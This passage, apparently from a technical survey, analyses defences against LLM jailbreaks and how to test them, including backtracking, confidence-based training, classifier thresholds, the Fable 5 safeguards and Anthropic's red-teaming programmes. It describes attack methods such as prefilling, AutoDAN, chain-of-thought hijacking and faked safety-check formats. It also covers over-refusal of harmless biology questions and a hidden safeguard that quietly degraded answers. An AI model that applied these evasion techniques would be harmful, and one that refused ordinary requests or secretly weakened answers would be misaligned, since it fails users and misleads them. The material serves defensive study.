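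A larger teacher did not reliably produce a safer student, but Qwen2.5 14B lost about half its score on general tests after learning from a very small teacher with 1.5 billion parameters. The students' unsafe answers usually still contained reasoning, so a model can learn to write a safety analysis without reaching the right conclusion. Many harmful prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer on a single try got safe answers more than half the time when Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each prompt.

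*Reasoned Safety Alignment* compares Answer-Then-Check with deliberative alignment most directly. It trains its own version of OpenAI's deliberative alignment on the same prompts, in which the model analyses the user's request instead of a planned answer. Reused PAIR prompts succeeded 15% of the time against this version and 10% against Answer-Then-Check without reinforcement learning, and over-refusal on XSTest was the same. The gap is 16 prompts out of 313, which is weak evidence that planning the answer first is better. This version of deliberative alignment also had no reinforcement learning stage, so the result is a poor guide to OpenAI's own models.

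### Backtracking from an unsafe start

Both methods make the model reason before it starts its answer. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) instead train the model to abandon an unsafe answer it has already started. They add a reset token to the vocabulary, and when the model produces it, the software returns only the text after it. The unsafe start stays in the model's input while it writes the new answer, which may help it identify what to avoid.

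To make training examples, the researchers cut an unsafe answer at random points until Llama Guard 2 classed the remaining start as unsafe. The fine-tuning loss is

loss = −ln p(reset, safe answer | prompt, unsafe start) − ln p(safe answer | prompt)

This training stage uses the unsafe start only as context, so it doesn't make the model more likely to write one. After this stage alone, Llama 3 8B used the reset token on only 0.2% of harmful prompts. Adding preference training, which rewarded the model for resetting after an unsafe start and penalised it for abandoning a safe one, raised the rate to 49.9%.

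Backtracking reduced the share of unsafe answers on 1,033 plain harmful prompts to 1.5%, from 5.2% with ordinary training on the same data. The advantage was larger when users could try repeatedly. With random sampling, a single try gave an unsafe answer 14.4% of the time without backtracking and 2.8% with it. Over ten tries, the chance of at least one unsafe answer was 66% without backtracking and 16% with it. These figures are lower than the 79% and 25% given by the formula from the first section, which assumes independent tries, because the failures cluster on certain prompts.

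Zhang and colleagues also attacked the model in four ways. One was prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the answer, as some services allow. Another was an adaptive attack, which searches for text that draws a harmful answer and makes the model unlikely to produce the reset token.

| Attack on Llama 3 8B | Success without backtracking | Success with backtracking | Answers with a reset |
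|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| GCG | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| Adaptive attack | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% |

In the AutoDAN row, the model reset in 84.5% of cases, but 37% of attacks still succeeded. Only 15.5% had no reset, so at least 21.5% of attacks must have obtained a harmful answer after the model had already abandoned one. The jailbreak prompt is still in the input after a reset, as it was when Kim and colleagues' rewrites failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a service could return a standard refusal after any reset. This would limit AutoDAN's success rate to 15.5%, but every needless reset would become a refusal instead of a short delay.

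On harmful prompts, backtracking added about a second before the first useful token and cut the rate of useful output by 12%. Resets also complicate streaming, but the models almost never reset on ordinary requests. Developers can make resets less likely by subtracting a constant from the reset token's logit. Subtracting 5 removed most of the delay and kept safety similar, while subtracting 20 doubled the share of unsafe answers.

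The unsafe starts in this training came from a data set, so they may not resemble the model's own mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model generate answers during training and teaches it to recover from the violations a critic finds in them. Zhang and colleagues say that none of their models is close to adequately robust against jailbreaks.

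### Rewarding confident answers

All the methods so far need somebody, or some other model, to say which answers are safe. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, try to do without that. They observed that safety-trained models are more confident when they refuse than when they comply with a jailbreak, and used this as the reward:

reward = −(1/T) Σₜ Hₜ

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer and Hₜ is the entropy of the model's prediction at token t. The model writes four answers to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more probable. Suppose a refusal has an average entropy of 0.5 and three harmful answers have 1.1, 1.2 and 1.2. The mean entropy is 1.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.29, so the refusal's reward is 1.7 standard deviations above the average reward and the others are 0.3 to 0.7 below it. The model therefore learns to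 refuse without any labelled data.

With 15,000 unlabelled prompts, this training cut the average success rate of 20 attacks from 15.7% to 0.9% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 17.2% to 0.1% on Qwen2.5 7B. Conventional preference training cut it to 1.8% and 4.0%, respectively. Most of the attack prompts had been developed on Llama 3.1 8B and reused on the other models. When a random search targeted each model directly, the trained Llama models resisted every attempt, but the Qwen models resisted only 71% to 89%. Rewarding high entropy (low confidence) instead made Llama 3.1 8B less safe, with attacks succeeding 27.9% of the time, so the training depends on confidence.

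Rewarding stock refusals risks over-refusal, but none of the benchmarks in the paper measures it. Shen and colleagues found that longer training made the models refuse harmless questions, including some mathematics problems, so they stopped after 30 steps. One attack prompt in the paper asks for a fictional scene in which a doctor recommends heroin for depression. The untrained model writes the scene, and the part printed in the paper contains nothing useful to an attacker. The trained model refuses. Shen and colleagues present the refusal as the better result, although a novelist might prefer the scene.

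The evidence that a model's confidence indicates safety is weaker than these results suggest. In the four models, the gap in entropy between safe and harmful answers was 0.6 to 1.0 standard deviations. If both groups followed normal distributions with equal spread, this would give an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.76. Entropy can still be good enough for training, where errors partly cancel over thousands of prompts, but it would be a poor way to detect individual harmful answers.

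Pathmanathan and Huang tested the premise more directly on their reasoning student models. They sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt and chose the one with the highest self-certainty, a measure of how concentrated the next-token probabilities are. Choosing this most confident answer instead of a single random one raised attack success by 46%, 76% and 87% on three benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, the increases were 54%, 94% and 146%.

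A likely explanation is that Shen and colleagues measured the confidence of refusals, which are short and formulaic in older chat models. A reasoning model writes a long analysis first, so its average confidence mostly reflects text that isn't a refusal. Vicuna's high confidence under AutoDAN attacks also shows that a model can produce a harmful answer with high confidence, in which case the reward would train it to comply. Even on a well-behaved model, the reward probably favours a stock refusal over a careful partial answer, because the partial answer can be worded in more ways. Builders should compare the entropy of safe and harmful answers on their own model before training with this reward.

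The students' unsafe answers were easier to identify by their similarity to the model before safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang compared the two models' activations at the last token and chose the answer for which the activations differed most. This cut attack success by 28% to 35% on the same benchmarks, but required eight answers per prompt and lowered scores on general tests by 8% to 11%. It barely changed the results against PAIR.

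### Does longer reasoning help?

The argument for longer reasoning is that a model can't work out what a disguised request means if it has to answer at once. OpenAI researchers tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) by giving o1-preview and o1-mini more computation for reasoning, without training them against the attacks. For many attacks, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. There were exceptions, notably attacks that exploited an ambiguity in the rules, where more time doesn't help much because the model can reason its way to either verdict.

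*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found the opposite effect. Attacks that placed a long stretch of harmless puzzle-solving before a harmful request succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on four commercial reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In an open model, the long reasoning drew attention away from the harmful words and weakened the internal refusal signal. The two results are compatible, because here the attacker chose what the model would think about, whereas in the earlier result the model used the extra computation to consider the request.

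Telling a reasoning model to consider safety is not enough either. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* tested DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini with instructions to check the user's request against safety policies while reasoning. Reused PAIR prompts still succeeded 30% of the time against DeepSeek-R1 and 25% against o4-mini, compared with 10% against the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to write a short summary and check it. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 19% of the harmless XSTest prompts. The models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of length, but a short check learned in training can evidently work better than a long one prompted only by instructions.

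However, attackers can imitate a fixed format. When the researchers added text to the prompt that looked like a check already in progress, the success rate of the reused PAIR prompts rose from 10% to 22%. Services can block this trick by rejecting prompts that contain the format's special markers. Distracting the model with a long task is harder to block, since many legitimate tasks need long reasoning. A sensible precaution is to place the check after the reasoning, just before the answer, and to test it on harmful requests that follow a long harmless task.

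## Setting the threshold and deciding what follows a flag

The builder of a detector has to choose a threshold and a response to flagged requests. These choices affect each other, because a low threshold is easier to justify if people who trigger it by mistake still get a useful answer.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 10 are harmful. Its classifier detects 95% of harmful exchanges and has a false positive rate of 0.05%. On average, it flags:

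- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 harmful exchanges
- 999,990 × 0.0005 ≈ 500 harmless exchanges

If the misses are independent, there is a 91% chance that the classifier catches 9 or 10 of the harmful exchanges. But 98% of its flags are mistakes, because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to 1. In general,

share of flags that are correct = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false positive rate and b is the base rate, the share of all exchanges that are harmful. In this example the result is 1.9%. Perfect detection would raise it only to 2.0%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 3.7%. A single flag is therefore weak evidence against a user. A company that closed accounts after one flag would mostly be punishing innocent people.

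To see what happens when the threshold moves, assume that the scores of harmless and harmful exchanges follow normal distributions with equal spread. The rates above then put the average harmful score 4.9 standard deviations above the average harmless one, and other thresholds give these results:

| False positive rate | Harmless exchanges flagged | Harmful exchanges missed, out of 10 | Share of flags that are correct |
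|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 0.5 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1.1 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 2.5 | 43% |

Each additional harmful exchange caught brings more false alarms than the last. Raising the false positive rate from 0.01% to 0.05% adds about 650 false alarms for each additional harmful exchange caught, and raising it from 0.05% to 1% adds about 21,000. Real scores are less regular than this example assumes, but the number of false alarms per additional catch usually rises in the same way.

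If the builder would accept up to 5,000 wrongful refusals to stop one harmful answer, 0.05% is a better choice than 1%, because moving to 1% would add 21,000 wrongful refusals for each additional harmful answer stopped. If flagged users instead get an answer from a decent weaker model, and this bothers them a tenth as much as a refusal, the 21,000 flags are equivalent to 2,100 refusals and 1% becomes the better choice.

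The detection rate is hard to measure on live traffic, because ten attacks among a million exchanges are too few and nobody has labelled them. Builders usually set the threshold on ordinary traffic, as Cunningham and colleagues did with WildChat, and then measure detection on test attacks. Estimating a very low false positive rate also takes a lot of data. If the true rate is 0.05%, a sample of 50,000 harmless exchanges would produce only about 25 mistaken flags, and the estimate would have a standard error of about 20% of the rate.

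### What can follow a flag

| Response | Cost to a legitimate user | What an attacker learns or gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Loses the answer, and sometimes the whole task | Learns that the attempt failed and can try another wording |
| Revise | Waits longer and may lose the detail they needed | Learns little, since a vague answer could have several causes |
| Fall back | Gets a weaker model's answer | Learns of the flag if there is a notice, and gets the weaker model's answer |
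| Ask for verification | Has to apply, prove who they are and wait | Learns which subjects the service restricts |
| Review later | Has no interruption, but the service keeps the conversation | Learns nothing at the time, but gets the full answer |

When a model works as an agent, a refusal can disrupt more than one answer. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test of Fable 5, used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where a block appeared as an error message. The report warns that one such error can stop a larger job shared by several agents. A refusal also gives attackers quick feedback. Anthropic accounts for this in its internal tests by letting an automated attacker see each block and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else.

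Fallback spares the user a refusal, and Anthropic calls it a far better experience. It suits risks that come from the stronger model's extra ability. If the older model can't do much harm with a request, the company can let it answer even a suspicious one. But the older model may be easier to attack. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests of the next version, Fable 5.1, ran on the fallback model. The fallback model therefore needs its own safeguards. Some customers may prefer a refusal to an answer from a different model, and *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* reports that Fable 5 offers both settings.

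Verification helps where the text of a request can't settle whether it is legitimate. A professional tester and a criminal may ask for exactly the same exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. Knowing who is asking changes the base rate:

odds that the request is harmful = base-rate odds × how many times likelier the score is for a harmful request

Suppose a request gets a score that is 100 times as likely for harmful requests as for harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 on this subject is harmful, this one has about a 9% chance of being harmful. If only one in a million requests from verified users is harmful, a request from a verified user with the same score has a 0.01% chance. The classifier can therefore use a much higher threshold for verified users. This is the reasoning behind trusted access, in which a company relaxes some safeguards for people or organisations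 it has vetted. This approach depends on the vetting, and anyone who steals a vetted account would get the relaxed safeguards too.

Review after the answer can tolerate many more false alarms. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation right after responding. Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, whether Claude refused, and a priority score for human review. The check needs little computation because the system still has the processed conversation in memory.

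On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. That false positive rate would be far too high for refusals, but here a mistake mainly takes up a reviewer's time. It still produces 10,000 flags per million harmless conversations, so reviewers have to rely on the priority score. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. But it can't undo an answer that has already been given, so it is better suited to misuse that continues over days than to a single dangerous set of instructions.

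Later review also affects the privacy of people who never trigger a flag. For Fable 5 and models of similar ability, Anthropic keeps all traffic, including that of business customers, for 30 days. It says it logs all human access to the data, doesn't train models on it and almost always deletes it afterwards. It also uses the stored conversations to find false positives.

### Fable 5's safety margin

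Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which was available to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training a rival model on its answers. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously to release the model quickly, and that they triggered a fallback to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions.

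The caution took the form of a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks on purpose. Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. In July, Anthropic published the four classes of request that its cybersecurity classifiers try to distinguish:

| Class | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
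| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Block until the company can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow, although the margin catches some |

A margin can make jailbreaks less useful as well as catching ambiguous requests. Imagine a classifier that scores requests from 0 to 100, where harmful requests score at least 70, and a jailbreak that lowers any score by 20 points. A harmful request that would have scored 80 now scores 60, so it gets through if the threshold is 70 but is blocked if the threshold is 45. At the lower threshold, the jailbreak only unblocks requests that would have scored below 65, which are probably harmless. But the classifier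 also blocks every harmless request between 45 and 70, even when no one is attacking. Even a wide margin fails against a jailbreak that lowers the score from 90 to 10.

In biology, the margin covered almost the whole subject. The outside test used 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 15 from each of eight subjects, to test Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as a control on the same questions.

| Subject | Questions Fable 5 blocked, out of 15 |
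|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Fable 5 blocked 43 questions (36%), including one about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Much of this blocking was intentional, because Anthropic had announced at launch that most biology and chemistry requests would go to the older model, though the report calls the biology result a misfire. The samples are small, and the difference between school biology and virology could be chance. Still, the classifier clearly responded more to subject than to danger, much like the probes that Schwarz tested on matched pairs. No computer security questions were blocked, but security workers may still have had trouble, since exam questions about concepts are unlike practical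 work on code.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that users complained of blocked harmless requests and of sessions that stopped in the middle of a task. CovertSwarm, a security-testing firm, writes in *Claude Fable 5* that a 5% fallback rate is nearly invisible to most office workers, but that for people doing security work, the affected 5% is the work they are there to do.

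### The hidden safeguard

If a request concerned cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, one of Fable 5's safeguards limited the quality of the answer without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the system card disclosed this and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

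Defenders may want to hide a flag because an attacker who doesn't know that a safeguard has acted can't easily work around it. But hiding it also harms legitimate users, who may waste days on poor advice when they could have switched to another model. They can't report a false positive they never see, so the company loses complaints that would help it correct the classifier. Outsiders who test the model may also mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model can do.

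Researchers and policy experts objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the practice "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage". By the next day Anthropic had apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible, warning that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. According to the change log in Anthropic's Fable 5 system card, this safeguard no longer differs in kind from the others. Lambert welcomed the quick change in his newsletter, Interconnects, but its post *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* adds that the change did not fully repair the broken trust.

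### Suspension, return and retraining

The export controls that followed the Amazon researchers' bypass came three days after the launch and barred only foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

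The 99% figure covers only one known technique, and the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had classed the bypass as minor because it reached only into the safety margin, so by its own account, programmers had more harmless requests flagged to prevent something that posed little danger. The company had a strong practical reason to accept this because it was working to get the controls lifted. But a model developer that closes every reported bypass this way will keep widening the margin, even when the reported behaviour is minor.

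After the return, some users thought the model itself had become less capable. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking group found that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anyone who evaluates a system with fallbacks should therefore record which model gave each answer.

In August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the fallback model, which for biology is now Opus 5.

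Better training data can cut false alarms without letting more attacks through, as with the harmless chemistry examples in Anthropic's earlier classifiers. In the earlier example with normal distributions, suppose better data moves the harmful and harmless scores half a standard deviation further apart. The builder can then raise the threshold and keep detection at 95%, while false alarms fall from 500 to 75, which happens to be an 85% cut. Anthropic's diagram shows the boundary moving to let more harmless requests through, so part of its improvement probably also came from a narrower margin. Anthropic says the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, which is too vague to show whether detection stayed the same.

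Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Because the model was better at cyberattacks, Anthropic again chose a wide margin, but it reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The new policy allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders normally have, but still blocks looking for them in compiled programs, which is more often part of an attack. On a sample of purely defensive coding sessions, Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked much less than Fable 5's, though more than those of Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

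Anthropic here counts a blocked use as a false positive only if the classifier is "not intended to block" it. If an authorised penetration tester makes a harmless request that falls in the high-risk class, blocking it does not count as a false positive. The total number of harmless requests blocked must therefore be higher than the company's false positive count.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so comparing them can reveal how much the safeguards reduce performance. paddo notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and attributes the difference to cyber safeguards acting on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Other builders could run the same comparison before a launch by testing their system on ordinary tasks with and without its classifiers.

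### Why the published rates can't be compared

The percentages in this history count different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5%, Fable 5 at launch | Sessions with a fallback, justified or not | All sessions |
| 0.03%, hidden safeguard | Traffic that Anthropic expected it to affect | All traffic |
| 0.05%, Anthropic's earlier weapons classifiers | Refused queries, justified or not | All queries |
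| 36%, outside test of Fable 5 | Blocked questions | 120 harmless exam questions |
| 0%, Fable 5.1 through the API without classifiers | Requests that the model itself refused | Harmless requests on sensitive subjects |
| 85%, August update | Reduction in biology fallbacks | Biology fallbacks before the update |

A session can contain one question or hundreds of steps. If a system flagged one request in 2,000 and flags were independent, a session of 100 requests would have a 4.9% chance of at least one flag. The system could therefore have fallbacks in nearly 5% of its sessions. But flags aren't independent, because a biologist may trigger them all day and a lawyer never. In the extreme case, 5% of sessions have every request flagged and the rest have none, so if all sessions are equally long, 5% of requests are flagged too. We can't tell from the share of sessions alone which case is closer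 to the truth.

To convert either share into a false positive rate, we would need to know which flags were justified. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, points out that Anthropic's figure of under 5% includes justified blocks, so it is only an upper limit on the share of sessions that the safeguards disrupted by mistake. The false positive rate for a particular group of users could be higher.

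The 36% block rate in the outside test depends on the choice of subjects. The classifier blocked 43 of the 60 questions on biology, chemistry, medicine and virology (72%) and none of the others. If those subjects made up 2% of a service's questions instead of half, the same classifier would block about 1.4% of all questions. So 36% and "under 5%" can both be accurate.

The 85% is a relative reduction, so it could describe a fall in biology fallbacks from 3% of sessions to 0.45%, or from 0.3% to 0.045%. The 0% for Fable 5.1 excludes the classifiers, which now seem to cause most of the over-refusal its users experience. To compare two systems usefully, a builder should send both the same harmless requests, report the results by subject, and count refusals and fallbacks separately.

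### The dispute over the wide margin

The critics' strongest evidence is that the restrictions burdened people doing valuable work. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that they hindered AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could use its best model for AI research while limiting everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Goldman reports that even Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic and praised the release, found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

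Anthropic replies that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. It also argues that misuse could be catastrophic and that skilled attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Legitimate medical research can also look dangerous. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

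The blogger thezvi defends Anthropic on similar grounds in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He thinks the practical alternative to being sent to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time, not a 1% fallback rate. He still wants the company to cut the rate to 1% and then 0.1%.

This defence works well for someone whose biology question goes to Opus 4.8, because that person is no worse off than before Fable 5 existed. It works less well for someone whose long task stops halfway, and it doesn't justify the hidden safeguard, because those users didn't know to switch to another model. The August update supports both sides. Much of the over-blocking was temporary, as Anthropic had promised, but much of it also came from an unfinished classifier rather than any real difficulty in telling a school question from weapons research. The right width for the margin also depends on how many attacks a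 narrower one would have let through, which fallback rates don't measure.

A better classifier solves only part of the problem for professional biologists and security testers, because much of their work is dual-use. Anthropic's answer is trusted access, which it planned at launch to give to a small number of life-science researchers. By September, its Life Sciences Verification Program was relaxing the biology safeguards for vetted people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, Fable 5.2 keeps strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations with beneficial projects can apply for Mythos through expanded verification programs. A hospital or security firm can probably manage such an application, but a student or independent researcher may find it harder to prove that they are trustworthy, and would then be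 left with the fallback model.

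## Testing the defence against attackers who adapt

A builder choosing a threshold needs to know how many attacks would get past it. Replaying recorded jailbreaks gives a quick estimate, but it is usually too low because real attackers change their methods when a defence stops them.

### Why a low score on old prompts says little

If a defence stops 99 of 100 recorded techniques and the tester tries each equally often, the attack success rate is 1%. But an attacker who finds the one technique that works will use it for every request and succeed nearly every time. Published defences with near-zero attack success rates on old prompts have repeatedly failed against adaptive attackers.

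The result also depends on which old prompts the tester picks. Anthropic reports that an outside partner tried harmful cybersecurity requests on Fable 5, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and that the model complied with none of them. But *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the security vendor 0DIN found 11 known jailbreaks that worked on the model's first day. The two tests may have covered different subjects or counted success differently. 0DIN had counted 130 for Opus 4.7 and 91 for Opus 4.8, so a fixed collection of jailbreaks can show progress between versions. However, the suspension of Fable 5 cut 0DIN's test short, so 11 is a minimum. The count also includes no attacks designed for Fable 5.

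Many recorded attacks would fail even without a defence. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their 2025 tests and got these attack success rates:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training | 16% |
| Safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The unprotected model's rate of 16% is low, probably because attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards. The defended model's 0.5% should therefore be compared with 16% rather than 100%. Before testing a defence with recorded prompts, a builder should run them on an undefended model and drop those that fail there.

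An automated attacker is a useful compromise between reusing old prompts and hiring human testers. The one Anthropic used on Fable 5 had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task. Automated testing is much cheaper than hiring people, but Anthropic's tasks were mostly simple, and the attacking model may miss weaknesses that people would find. Cunningham and colleagues also advise regular human testing, because a builder who relies only on synthetic tests can end up fitting the defence to a limited set of cases.

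### How to design the test

Attacking a system to find its weaknesses is called red teaming. A sound test has five steps:

1. Choose target questions that a real attacker would need answered.
2. Get answers from a model without safeguards, to use as the standard for grading.
3. Fix the highest acceptable refusal rate and set the defence's thresholds to meet it.
4. Pay skilled people to attack the system, and tell them how it works.
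5. Log their attempts and hours.

Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented example. For the first test, Sharma and colleagues wrote ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, choosing ones whose answers would not spread dangerous knowledge. Only four reports from attackers answered the hardest question well enough, while more than 30 did so for the easiest, so a different set of ten could have given a quite different result.

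To grade the answers, the researchers had an unprotected model answer each question and turned the key points into a marking list. As in the 2026 tests, an answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half the unprotected model's average score, such as 5 points against 10. This standard excludes jailbreaks that get an answer but leave the model too confused to be useful. It can also overrate attacks. The best reports mostly relied on innocent-sounding versions of the questions, or on answers that earned points by being very long.

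The researchers recruited testers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. Each report could earn up to $15,000, and the programme paid $95,000 in total. Participants knew the system's design and usually got one retry after learning which of their answers had passed. A real attacker would get less help. But an answer earned full credit once it had half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, so participants had little reason to improve it further. The 2026 programme added a bonus for answers with at least 75% of the detail.

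To estimate hours, the researchers divided the usage logs into short periods and counted those in which each person was active. The 2026 programme used five-minute periods, so 24 active periods would count as two hours. The researchers then adjusted the totals using the hours participants reported. The best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic's announcement gives the figure as more than 3,000. Participants may have overstated their hours, which would make the estimate too high.

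None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of the unprotected model's answers. Nine reports contained more than six answers that met that standard, and none contained more than five at full detail.

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would still show a worrying gap. But a partial jailbreak is much less useful for a task with many steps. Sharma and colleagues' most successful participant got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. An attacker who needed detailed answers at all ten steps of a task, and had a 60% chance at each, would have a 0.6% chance of success (0.6¹⁰). This assumes that the steps are independent, and a real attacker could also retry the hard ones with other jailbreaks. Builders should therefore report how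 many questions each attack got answers to, as Sharma and colleagues did, as well as whether any attack got answers to them all.

The main weakness of the 2025 test was the prototype's refusal rate of about 44%. Nearly all the refused requests would have been harmless, and no company could offer such a service, so the test is poor evidence about a system people would use.

For their next system, Sharma and colleagues set limits on refusals and false positives before choosing thresholds. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while adding no more than 0.5 percentage points to refusals in multi-turn WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench, and keeping false positives on single WildChat prompts to at most 5%. A builder who loosens the thresholds after the test has to run the attacks again, because the old result no longer applies.

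### The public demonstration of February 2025

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers for chemical weapons content. Participants had a week to get detailed answers to eight questions, and getting each answer unlocked the next question. According to Anthropic's February 2025 report on the demonstration, 339 people took part and together spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 interactions.

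Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another jailbreak to be borderline universal, because it required giving the model parts of one answer and changing the method for some questions. The four participants received $55,000 in total.

In Anthropic's demonstration, people found a universal jailbreak within a week. If it had ended after five days, Anthropic could truthfully have reported that about 2,600 hours of attacks had produced none (assuming people spent about the same time on it each day). Sharma and colleagues' automated test of their improved chemical-weapons classifiers had also found no single technique that got answers to all its questions. The demonstration probably used the same or very similar classifiers, so the automated test had probably missed a weakness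 that people could find.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a real service it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses as it found them. But real attackers have more than a week, and a successful attack could be worth more to them than the top prize of $20,000.

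The grader, a Claude model, wrongly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, including 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that a rerun would have changed 0.26% of all results. A builder can avoid most of these refusals by grading with a model that has no refusal training.

### Counting vulnerabilities

Cunningham and colleagues used similar tests to compare the four systems whose compute and refusal rates were given earlier. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got a system to answer more than five of the eight questions by the same half-detail standard. Because some systems faced many more attacks than others, they divided each system's count by the number of queries.

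With so few vulnerabilities, chance has a large effect on these rates. If vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k vulnerabilities) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

Here λ is the expected number of vulnerabilities. The lower limit of the 95% interval is the λ that gives a 2.5% chance of finding at least as many vulnerabilities as were observed, and the upper limit is the λ that gives a 2.5% chance of finding that many or fewer. The final system had one vulnerability, so its upper limit solves e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025, which gives λ = 5.57. Dividing by 0.198 million queries gives 28.1 vulnerabilities per million queries.

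| System | Guarded model | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Final system, with probe | Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

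All four intervals overlap, and a true rate of 15 per million would fit every row. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, though, so it is better to compare two systems directly. The first and last systems had 14 vulnerabilities in 893,000 queries, and the last system received 22% of those queries. If the two were equally robust, each vulnerability would have a 22% chance of belonging to the last system, and the chance of it having at most one would be

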